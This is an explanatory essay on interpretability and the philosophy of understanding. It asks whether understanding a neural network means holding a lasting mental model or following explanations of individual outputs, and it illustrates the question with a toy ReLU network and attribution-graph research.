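# What it is to understand a neural network: persistent models versus explanations of outputs

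## Two things people mean by understanding a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers using a large set of adjustable values called weights. Chatbots and image classifiers work this way. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody sets the weights by hand. Because nobody designed the network's inner steps, researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out what those steps are.

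Researchers often say their goal is to "understand" a neural network, which can mean two different things. Someone may have a mental model of the network, a working picture in their head that they can use to predict what it would do in cases they have never seen. Or they may have just followed an explanation of one particular output, which this report calls an explanatory episode. When a mechanic uses a mental model of an engine to explain to a driver why the car stalled this morning, the driver goes through an explanatory episode, which may or may not help them predict what the car will do tomorrow.

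### What is inside a network

A network consists of small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. An explanation of a single output therefore mostly describes activations, while a description of the whole network has to describe the weights.

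Anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight, but that is not enough to understand the network. Language models, the networks that produce text, have billions of weights, and *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as deep and wide computational graphs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because researchers can observe the network exactly, alter it at any point, and know what each part does arithmetically, yet still not understand the system.

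Describing a network unit by unit works poorly because many units respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers use "feature" for the internal pattern and others for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. One popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites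 activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list.

A circuit is a connected set of components or features that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. Circuit research pursues both kinds of understanding. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that seeks the circuit for a whole capability, which researchers test on a dataset of prompts, from work that traces how features interact on one query.

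Researchers check a claim about a feature or circuit by changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect on the output. These interventions include switching a component off (ablation), copying in its activation from another run (patching), and pushing the activations along a chosen direction (steering).

### One output or the whole network

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) draw the usual distinction between explainability, which concerns why a system gave an output, and interpretability, which concerns how the system works inside. They also separate local explanations, which concern individual predictions, from global ones, which concern overall behaviour. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes the distinction between local and global exact. It defines an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network that closely approximates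 its outputs over some region of possible inputs. The explanation is local if that region is everything within a distance *r* of one chosen input, and global if it is the whole range of inputs for which people mean to use the network.

A loan example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) shows how an explanation of one decision can fail to explain a network's decisions in general. For one applicant, income may explain the decision well, because anyone else with the same income would probably get the same answer regardless of age. Across all applicants, income alone may explain little, because the network's decisions depend on income in combination with debt. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of how people read such explanations, notes that local explanations require the user to infer broader patterns from individual examples.

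The local/global distinction is about the explanation, while the distinction between an episode and a mental model is about the person. A correct global description that nobody has learned is not a mental model, and a local explanation may teach an attentive reader something general.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explained a real output of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt, the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals promoted "Austin". A more direct shortcut operated alongside this two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features,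 found by tracing a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is a good, experimentally supported explanation of one output. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it.

### Three networks that agree at x = 2

A network small enough to hold in one's head shows exactly what a single explanation can leave open. It takes one number, *x*. Its two hidden units compute

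h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x),

and its output is h1 + c·h2, where *c* is a weight. Consider three such networks, identical except that *c* is 0 in one, −1 in another and +1 in the last.

At x = 2, unit 1 has activation 2 and unit 2 has activation ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output is 2 + c·0 = 2 for any *c*. The same explanation, that unit 1 passed the input on and unit 2 was inactive, is therefore correct for all three networks. At x = −3, the activations are 0 and 3 and the output is 3c, which is 0, −3 and 3 for c = 0, −1 and +1. Across all inputs, the network with c = 0 replaces negative numbers with 0, the one with c = −1 returns its input unchanged, and the one with c = +1 returns the absolute value of its input.

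| | c = 0 | c = −1 | c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 2, unit 1 removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2, unit 2 removed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 2, unit 2 forced to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x = −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| x = −3, unit 1 removed | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| x = −3, unit 2 removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who knows *c* can fill in the whole table without running anything. The explanation at x = 2 is not enough to tell which of the three networks it describes, and removing units at that input would not help, because each removal has the same effect in all three. One would have to think of forcing the silent unit on. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Dallas example, reports a version of this problem at full scale. Its graphs show only active features by default, although an output sometimes depends on another feature staying inactive.

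Suppose our reader generalises from x = 2 in the network with c = −1 and concludes that unit 1 copies the input to the output and unit 2 never does anything. Her rule predicts every output correctly, but it is wrong about the mechanism. For negative inputs, unit 2 produces the output, so removing it at x = −3 changes the output to 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. Her rule fully meets the first standard but fails the second for negative inputs. A person can thus have a lasting mental model that predicts every output and still misdescribes how the network produces it.

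### When explanations add up

The reader then gets a second explanation, for the same network at x = −3. Unit 1 was inactive, unit 2 had activation 3, and multiplying that 3 by the output weight *c* gave −3, so *c* is −1. She can now predict every output and the effect of removing either unit. She has built a complete mental model from two explanations, without being given a general description of the network.

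So the two notions are not opposed in principle. But the example is an easy case. The reader already knew the form of the network and lacked only one number. There were only two situations to cover, positive input and negative input. Each explanation was complete, and the units were already the right parts to talk about.

None of this obviously holds for a language model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute. Its largest version had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token (a word or piece of a word). A ten-token prompt therefore activates at most about 2,350 features, fewer than one in ten thousand. A network with *n* ReLU units also has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and silent units, which is more than a billion for thirty units. Some combinations may never occur, and neighbouring ones may share most of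 their mechanism, so this count is an upper limit on the difficulty. It doesn't prove that explanations of individual episodes can't be combined into an understanding of the whole network.

The explanations are also worse than the ones in the toy case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may correctly identify one causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues compare their account of a prompt to an approximation of a curve around one point, which becomes less accurate further from that point.

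Whether many such accounts combine into something general is an empirical question, and the early evidence is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues also extracted connections between features that do not depend on any prompt, the large-scale counterpart of knowing *c*, but found most of them hard to understand. They did better with two-number addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, much as two cases cover the toy network. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports an intermediate result for one much-studied grammatical task in three language models. No single circuit produced the correct answers, since the circuit changed with the structure of the prompt, but the circuits fell into clusters. If that pattern is common, a person might need only one good explanation per cluster rather than one per prompt.

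### Three questions inside "lasting"

The intuitive claim that a mental model lasts, unlike an episode, combines three questions that have different answers.

Retention is about whether, a month later and without the explanation in front of her, the reader still knows that *c* is −1. She may have forgotten the number and remember only that she once found it all very clear.

An explanation's reach is the range of other inputs it holds for. "Unit 1 passed the value on, unit 2 was silent" holds for every positive input and no negative one, however long she remembers it.

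Carry-over is how well an account applies to other networks, including later versions of the same one. Suppose retraining moves *c* from −1 to +1. Our reader still remembers her mental model perfectly, but the model, which used to cover every input, is now wrong for all negative numbers. Nothing she could observe at x = 2 would reveal the error. The explanation of the output at x = 2 is still correct. Reach and carry-over can conflict because the more an account covers about one network, the more of it retraining can make false. Barez and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem. If developers keep updating a network after deployment, earlier evaluations describe a version that is no longer running, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

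### A working definition and what it favours

The field has no agreed formal account of what it is trying to produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition even of a "mechanistic description". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues give the most explicit working definition of understanding in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities. The review notes that it need not reflect the view of any one of them. It defines understanding a network's decision-making process as "the ability to use knowledge about the mechanisms" behind it to predict the network's behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

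This definition mostly favours the mental model, because it requires an ability to handle arbitrary inputs, which a reader with one explanation at x = 2 lacks. The review's short history of the field also supports this reading. It associates an earlier strand of research with the question of why a network made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability with how a network solves a general class of problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They also expect a good explanation to let its holder predict new data, so people who meet one definition will often meet the other.

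Sharkey and colleagues' definition is looser than it first appears because of the word "or". Our reader with her single explanation knows that at x = 2 the output comes through unit 1. If her practical goal is to make the network output 0 at that input, she can use this knowledge of a mechanism and switch unit 1 off, which works in any of the three networks. Read literally, the definition implies that she understands something about the network's decision-making, although she cannot predict what it will do at x = −3. The definition also does not require retention, so a researcher who can predict the network's behaviour only with her notes open meets it as well as one who can do so from memory.

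## Arguments that understanding is a lasting state or ability

A researcher who can predict a network's behaviour only with her notes open has knowledge she can use, but it is less clear whether she understands the network. Many philosophers take understanding to be something a person has rather than something that happens to them, but they disagree about what it is. On one view, it is a mental representation of the thing understood, like a map or model. On another, it is an ability, regardless of what mental process produces it.

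Writers often conflate these views, largely because of the word "grasp". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes what a person grasps (a proposition, a system, a relation) from what grasping is (a kind of knowledge, an attitude, an ability). Two people can agree that a mechanic grasps how the parts of an engine depend on one another but disagree about whether this means having a mental picture of the engine or being able to work with engines.

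### Actual and possible connections

Both views can draw on a contrast Robert Nozick made in 1981, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Nozick wrote that an explanation "locates something in actuality" by showing its connections with other actual things, whereas understanding places it "in a network of possibility" by showing the connections it would have to things that are not actual.

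In the Dallas example, the route through Texas to "Austin" is an explanation in Nozick's sense. Someone who also knows what the network would have produced for Oakland has begun to place the output among possibilities.

Nozick's contrast between explanation and understanding is one of degree. Even a bare explanation carries some information about what did not happen. If faulty wiring caused a fire, for example, then, other things equal, sound wiring would have meant no fire. Understanding extends to more of these possibilities, but that has no bearing on whether it lasts, because a person could see a whole network of possibilities and lose sight of it an hour later.

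### Understanding as an inner representation

Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, argues that understanding a thing involves having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. He reasons that understanding a thing has to do with being able to manipulate it, but that because understanding is mental, it can require only mental manipulations. One can understand a planet's orbit, for example, without moving the planet.

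In that definition, the representation is a mental structure with content that the mind can transform. Manipulating it means turning it into a slightly different representation, for instance to correct a small mistake or deal with a similar case. The manipulation is useful if the altered representation supports good inferences about the thing being understood, and the situation determines which alterations matter. A student may therefore understand a period of history in an introductory class but not in a room full of experts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Carter objected in 2014 that it would be more natural to say the student understands a little in both rooms.

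A more serious worry is that a person can fluently manipulate a representation that is consistent but false. Wilkenfeld could add a requirement that the representation be mostly accurate. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues instead that it need not be accurate, so long as the person can manipulate it to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. On his view, the reader whose rule for the two-unit network gave every output but misdescribed the mechanism understands the network if she cares only about outputs.

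Dellsén (2020) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, or of its contextually relevant parts. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands the phenomenon.

Dellsén defines a model as a structure together with a key that specifies what each part represents. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, become part of a model of predators and prey only when someone interprets their variables as the sizes of two populations. A *dependency* model represents which things depend on which others, causally or otherwise, and which do not. Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, and one can improve understanding overall either by accepting some distortion to cover more or by leaving things out to avoid distortion. The word "sufficiently" marks a threshold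 that varies with context.

The word "grasps" ought to introduce the inner representation, but Dellsén deliberately leaves it as a placeholder. Some psychologists hold that people reason with mental models. He regards this as an empirical question and requires only that the mind can represent the model somehow, perhaps as a set of propositions. He is precise about what the representation has to be like, but says almost nothing about what it is to have one or how long one must have it.

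Dellsén's main argument is that understanding can grow without any explanation of the thing understood. Suppose an electron goes left or right with equal chance and nothing in the system settles which. Learning this does not explain why it went left rather than right, but anyone who has learned it understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause. Kareem Khalifa objects that a probability can explain even an outcome like this one. Dellsén therefore adds cases that involve no chance. If the constant that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces (about 1/137) has no explanation, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than those who had not.

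Interpretability researchers can learn facts about a network that don't explain any of its outputs. For example, they might find that a component makes no difference to any output on some task. That finding still belongs in a good account of the network.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, keep the core of Dellsén's account but argue that it does not ensure that the dependencies a person grasps relate properly to scientific models. They also argue that it overlooks how often scientific understanding includes an awareness of where a model stops being reliable. This awareness is important for neural networks because an explanation drawn from one prompt rarely includes its limits.

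Stephen Grimm pays more attention to what the mind has to do. His doctoral dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005), describes grasping a dependence as being able to anticipate how changing one element will, other things equal, change another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later applied this idea to causal maps, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one that it affects. In one such map, Z and Y both affect S, S affects R and X, Y also affects X, and X affects W. Grimm calls these maps "mobile" because their variables have no fixed values. A change in Z can change S, which can change R and X, and X can then change W, while Y stays the same. Someone who had only memorised the drawing could report that an arrow joins S to X. Grimm argues that to understand the system, she needs a mind as mobile as the map,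 so that she can vary any of the variables and work out what follows.

Grimm's account belongs partly to each view, because the map is a representation but taking it up properly is an ability. An attribution graph resembles one of Grimm's maps with the values filled in for one prompt. A reader who wants a mobile map has to work out for herself what would happen at other values.

Grimm also explains why a sense of grasping can mislead. Conspiracy theorists and alchemists also "see" how things fit together. He thinks our capacity to grasp dependencies is only conditionally reliable, and that much depends on the quality of a person's background beliefs.

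### Understanding as an ability

Alison Hills writes about understanding why something is so. In one of her examples, a person accepts on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. Hills argues that such a person lacks "cognitive control" of the relation between the claims.

In 2009 she had described six abilities that understanding why requires, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. Someone who understands why *p* can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, infer *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the reason when told *p*. For a similar pair, *p′* and *q′*, they can also infer *p′* from *q′* and give *q′* as the reason when told *p′*.

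Hills's requirement about similar cases extends her account beyond the single case. To fully understand why the network answered "Austin", one would have to follow the researchers' account, restate it in other words, say what to expect from the prompt about Oakland, and work back from "Sacramento" to the California features. By this standard, nobody fully understands even one output unless they can also explain and predict some similar ones. The demand is fairly modest, because Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and it falls well short of requiring a theory of the whole network.

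Christoph Kelp objects to every account that makes manipulation necessary for understanding. He describes a being that knows everything but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Intuitively, it understands everything, though it manipulates nothing. But a being can have an ability without ever using it, so the example does little to weaken an ability view. To challenge that view, Kelp would need a being that knows everything but *could not* draw the inferences, and it is much less obvious that such a being understands.

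Ludwig Wittgenstein made the classic case for separating understanding from inner processes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In sections 143 to 155, which concern people learning to continue series of numbers, he imagines a man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. The man may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed the differences 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply continued without any particular thought. Wittgenstein argues that the formula's coming to mind cannot be the understanding, because it could come to someone who had no idea what to do with it. The circumstances in which the thought came to the man justify him in saying that he understands. Wittgenstein concludes that understanding is not a mental process, although some mental processes are characteristic of it.

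His remarks on duration support the same conclusion. A person can be in continuous pain from yesterday until it eases at noon, but if someone has understood a word since yesterday, it would be odd to add "continuously" or to ask when the understanding eased. In a note near section 149 he asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. The question sounds silly because knowing how to play is not an activity that goes on for a stretch of time. It is closer to being able to swim, which remains true of a swimmer who is busy with something else.

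These passages treat understanding as something that lasts, but that alone does not mean they support the inner-model view. Wittgenstein considers the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus in the mind or brain. He objects that there should then be two separate ways to check for that state, by what the apparatus does and by how it is built. This raises a problem for the claim that a researcher has a mental model of a network. If the only evidence is that she predicts well, the claim adds nothing to saying that she can predict. A defender of mental models can reply that her mistakes are further evidence, since someone who reasons from a faulty model should make errors where the model is wrong.

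### A forgotten proof and an unexplained skill

Suppose someone reads a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The proof starts with one dot. Adding three dots around two of its sides makes a 2-by-2 square, adding five more makes a 3-by-3 square, and so on. She follows the proof and is satisfied. An hour later she remembers that the result is true but has no idea why.

Whether she understood it depends on what she could do at the time. If she only agreed to each line, she met few of Hills's conditions even then. But she may have been able to work out that if the series starts at 3 instead of 1, every total is one less than a square. In that case she had the ability, and presumably some inner representation of the squares, for less than an hour.

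The definitions given by Wilkenfeld, Dellsén, Grimm and Hills allow understanding to last but do not require it to last for any minimum time. By their standards, she understood the proof at three o'clock and no longer did at four, which fits the ordinary remark that she understood it once and has forgotten. Michael Strevens, who holds that grasping a correct explanation is enough for understanding, would agree that she understood it at three. Her case also fits Michael Lynch's distinction between the act of coming to understand and the state of understanding.

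It is less clear whether the researcher still understands if a glance at a sketch of the dots would bring everything back. Dellsén requires the mind to represent the model, so a sketch in a drawer does not count. Defenders of the ability view have to settle how much help a person can need and still have the ability. Someone whose French returns after a day in Paris can speak French, but someone who needs a dictionary and ten minutes for each sentence cannot. The researcher with her notes open is somewhere between the two.

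The reverse case is a person who predicts well for years and cannot say how. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell a chick's sex but cannot cite any grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument from Linda Zagzebski's work that it is easy to grant that such a person *knows* the chick's sex, but much harder to grant that someone understands the American Civil War if they cannot explain it or describe how its elements depend on one another. Grimm, on the other hand, thinks that people can understand things they cannot put into words.

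Both may be right, because someone who "cannot say how" may lack either the words or the knowledge. Some mechanics are hopeless at explaining but know exactly what will happen if a hose comes loose. Such a mechanic has a mobile map, so she passes Grimm's test, but she fails Hills's requirement to explain in one's own words. The chicken-sexer, at least as philosophers tell the story, can only sort chicks and has no idea what the difference between them depends on, so she fails both Grimm's test and Dellsén's. Her ability is still reliable and lasting, so an ability view is incomplete until it specifies which abilities count as understanding.

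A long-time user of a chatbot who can tell which requests it will refuse is much like the chicken-sexer. Sharkey and colleagues' definition excludes this user's predictions, however good, because they aren't based on knowledge of the mechanisms.

### Is any special ability needed?

Hills, Grimm and Wilkenfeld all suppose that understanding requires something that ordinary knowledge does not. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Sullivan points out that knowledge requires abilities too. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right in similar circumstances. But this skill is unremarkable, and what she knows is an ordinary proposition. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". He thinks scientists' normal practice of testing explanations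 and discarding inadequate ones accounts for whatever grasp of possibilities understanding requires.

Hills's defenders can answer that Sullivan has described a different ability. The driver acquires her knowledge by using her ability, whereas Hills is concerned with what a person can do with an explanation once she has it. Seeing that a light is red does not enable the driver to work out how the junction would behave with longer green phases. This answer is not decisive, because Sullivan or Khalifa could treat that further skill as more knowledge, about how the lights work together. The disagreement then depends on whether a person could know all the relevant facts and still be unable to apply them to a new case.

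People can pass on knowledge by telling one another things, so if understanding takes nothing beyond knowledge, a well-tested report on a network could give its readers understanding simply by informing them. Hills thinks testimony rarely works this way, since people seldom acquire a skill by being told something. Grimm offers a counterexample in which someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and the listener immediately understands why they were late. But the listener already knows how traffic affects journeys. Readers of a report on a language model often have no such background, so the example is weaker evidence that a report would give them understanding.

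Sullivan and Khalifa argue only that understanding has no special psychology. This gives no reason to think that understanding is brief, since knowledge can last for decades.

### Whole systems and piecemeal explanations

Kästner and Crook (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in explainable AI research, in which researchers develop many separate explanation methods and match each to a particular context. One method, LIME, approximates a classifier with a simple linear model to show which input features mattered for a given classification. Another identifies changes to the input that would have altered the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that both are useful, but neither shows how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or lets anyone predict how the network will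 behave in new contexts. They argue that collecting more such explanations does not solve the problem, because the results often remain unconnected.

One example is CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would identify what mattered for the output, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about those neurons can anticipate the same mistake with other labels and objects.

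Kästner and Crook want *holistic* explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained network. These differ from the global explanations described earlier. A plot of how one input feature affects the output on average is a global explanation, but it reveals very little about how the network works inside. A holistic explanation requires a long, coordinated investigation with many methods, like those biologists carry out on organisms.

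They treat a study by Chris Olah and colleagues as a model for such work. The study examined the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families, and traced their connections back to the input. They used artificial images to rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised only certain curved objects. The team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the original, and it responded to images in much the same way. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

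Rebuilding a mechanism from one's own account of it is very strong evidence of ability. But the curve circuit occupies only the early layers of InceptionV1, and the CLIP finding concerns one type of neuron, so these cases do not show that anyone understands a whole network. They do support the claim that knowledge of mechanisms applies more widely than an explanation of one output. In reply to the worry that large networks are too complex, Kästner and Crook themselves concede that relatively abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough, without details of individual parameters.

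They answer critics who think researchers will never keep up with new systems by arguing that insights about one language model may well transfer to others. They have less evidence for this hope, which is mainly theoretical, because they expect systems that perform complex tasks efficiently to converge on similar ways of working. Experiments on several networks can test that prediction.

A holistic explanation usually consists of diagrams and text. Kästner and Crook say that grasping an element of a system involves using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete further tasks. By that standard, reading even a complete written account of a network would not be enough to grasp its elements.

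### What someone who claims to understand a network would need

Suppose a researcher claims to understand how a language model answers questions about state capitals. Accounts of understanding differ on what would make her claim true.

| Account of understanding | What the researcher would need |
|---|---|
| Manipulable representation | A picture of the mechanism that she can adjust, for instance from Dallas to Oakland, to reach useful conclusions |
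| Dependency model | A largely correct view of which components affect which others, and which make no difference, covering enough of the mechanism |
| Mobile map | The ability to say what would follow if any feature on her map were stronger, weaker or absent |
| Cognitive control | The ability to explain an answer in her own words, to reason from mechanism to answer and back, and to do the same for a similar prompt |
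| Wittgenstein's ability view | The ability to go on correctly to new cases, whatever is or is not in her head |
| Knowledge without special abilities | Knowledge, on good grounds, of a correct explanation of how the network does it |

Suppose engineers retrain the network and the mechanism changes. The researcher's picture of the mechanism immediately fails Dellsén's accuracy requirement for the new version, whether or not she finds out. She keeps her cognitive control over the old version, which may lead her to give confident but mistaken reasons for the new version's answers. Søndergaard's account does not require accuracy, so she can still count as understanding the new version as long as her old picture serves her purposes.

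## Arguments that understanding comes through explanations

Several philosophers give the explanatory episode the main role in understanding, though few hold that understanding is itself a momentary event. By the episode, some mean the feeling of insight, some the act of grasping an explanation, and some the explanation itself, as an answer to someone's question. On any of these views, a researcher who has just followed the explanation of why the network answered "Austin" may have understood something, even if she could not predict its answers to very different prompts.

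### The feeling of insight

Philosophers of science have long distrusted the feeling that something suddenly makes sense, which is the part of understanding that people notice most. Carl Hempel complained in 1966, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that an answer can give someone "a sense of having attained some understanding" and still be inadequate for science, which needs claims that observation can test. On his own account, one explains why a metal bar rusted by stating the relevant conditions, such as the moisture in the air and the composition of the bar, adding a law that connects those conditions with rust, and deducing that the bar would rust. The quality of the deduction doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it enlightening. J. D. Trout renewed the complaint in 2002, arguing that overconfidence and hindsight bias routinely produce the feeling of understanding.

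This is no reason to think that understanding itself is subjective. Michael Friedman pointed out in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since it requires belief, yet few people conclude that knowledge is subjective. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. With the two-unit network, for example, a reader may wrongly decide after one example that unit 2 never does anything, and still feel that she understands the network. Another reader may work out that *c* is −1 and be able to fill in the whole table without any feeling of understanding.

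De Regt's argument rules out using the feeling of understanding as a test of understanding. But something else may happen in the same moment, and the feeling only sometimes accompanies it.

### Grasping a correct explanation

In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) starts from what he calls the simple view, that someone understands why a phenomenon occurs when they grasp a correct explanation of it. He first defended this view in 2013. He thinks explanation is essential to scientific understanding, so he disagrees with Dellsén, who thinks people can understand things that have no explanation.

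Strevens holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, because knowing one is not enough. He imagines a biology student learning about effective population, a number that biologists put into a simplified model in place of the real population. The model assumes that animals mate at random. Where they mate with their neighbours instead, it underestimates inbreeding and random genetic change, and using a smaller population corrects the error. The formula for effective population depends on the circumstances. For a herd with *m* breeding males and *f* breeding females, a standard one is 4mf/(m + f), so 10 males and 90 females count as 36 animals rather than 100. The student learns by rote such formulas and when to use each, and he gets the right answers. He also knows, from a competent teacher, the correct explanation of why a gene variant is dying out. But his understanding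 is limited, because he has little idea why he should not use the real population.

A physics student has a similar problem with a block sliding down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the block moves along the slope, so a second force must be acting on it. That force comes from the slope, which the block presses on and which pushes back at right angles to its surface. Beginners have trouble finding this force because the slope appears to be doing nothing. If the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope rises at 30 degrees, the slope pushes back with about 8.7 newtons, and the two forces add up to 5 newtons directed down the slope. A student who has memorised where to draw the second force for a slope, but draws it in the wrong place for anything else, has not fully understood it.

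Strevens concludes that grasping a property is being able to recognise instances of it. The grasp improves as the ability becomes more accurate and covers more varied instances. A person grasps a whole explanation by recognising its components and the structure that connects them. Recognition need not be visual, since one can recognise that 41 is prime, but a person must be able to do it without help from others. After the Second World War, physics laboratories employed scanners, people who looked through large numbers of photographs for the tracks of protons and other particles. A good scanner could spot the tracks reliably but had no idea how to produce such a photograph, so the skill added very little to her grasp of what a proton is.

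Strevens also has to exclude recognition by rote. Suppose mathematicians call the primes between 15 and 30 "thrimes", and someone learns only that the word names some property shared by 17, 19, 23 and 29 and by no other number. He can sort numbers perfectly without knowing what the property is. Strevens therefore counts an ability to recognise a property only if it also enables the person to think about that property. This learner's ability doesn't count, because he thinks about thrimes by means of the word and recognises them by means of the list, and the two are almost unrelated.

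Strevens starts from explanations, but he ends up requiring an ability, since to understand a single phenomenon one must be able to recognise the parts of its explanation elsewhere. A reader who grasps the explanation of the two-unit network at x = 2 must be able to tell which unit would be active at other inputs, including x = −3. She still cannot predict the output at x = −3, because she does not know *c*. She can therefore work out something about other inputs, but much less than she could with a mental model of the whole network.

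The scanners have a close parallel in interpretability. Someone who follows the Dallas graph reads labels such as "Texas" that researchers attached to the features. If she cannot find or check such a feature herself, by Strevens's standard she grasps the explanation less well than the people who drew the graph.

Strevens also writes that grasp is hard to destroy once someone has it, but his examples (taking off one's glasses, going to sleep and losing one's sight) don't involve forgetting. He accepts that permanent mental impairment could destroy grasp by removing the knowledge behind it. Ordinary forgetting can remove the same knowledge, so he gives no reason to expect a reader to retain an explanation of a network for a month.

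### Explanations as answers to someone

Hempel's deductions are explanations even if nobody reads them. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein instead starts from the act of explaining, in which someone says or writes something with the intention of making a matter understandable to an audience. An explanation therefore has a speaker, a hearer and an occasion, much like an explanatory episode.

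An act of explaining can fail, though, because the explainer may intend to make something clear and the audience may still not understand it. Achinstein treats episodes of explaining as central to explanation but does not equate them with understanding. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that theories of this kind leave explanation without any objectivity. If an explanation only has to satisfy its audience, a false one might be as acceptable as a true one.

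Philosophers also disagree about how good an answer must be to give understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Duncan Pritchard's in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Pritchard thinks she would go on asking questions until she saw how the cause and the effect are connected. Bradford Skow similarly argues that one can know litmus paper turned red because it was in acid without understanding why it turned red. Grimm replies that such a high standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why they are watering, even if she knows none of the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa holds that people in such cases do understand, though perhaps not very much.

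Sliwa's answer seems right for the "Austin" case. "Because the prompt mentioned Dallas" is a correct answer at the same level as the one about the onions. Explaining that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin adds the kind of connection Pritchard's learner was asking for, and a reader who follows it understands the output better.

### How the act produces the state

Lynch, in *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, connects episodes with lasting understanding most directly. He says that "understanding", like "perceiving", can name either a state a person is in or an act she performs. In his account, the state concerns how things depend on one another, helps the person give justified explanations, and disposes her to draw further justified inferences about actual and hypothetical cases. For example, a driver who understands her car knows that it will not move without the battery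 and that the battery will not charge without the alternator.

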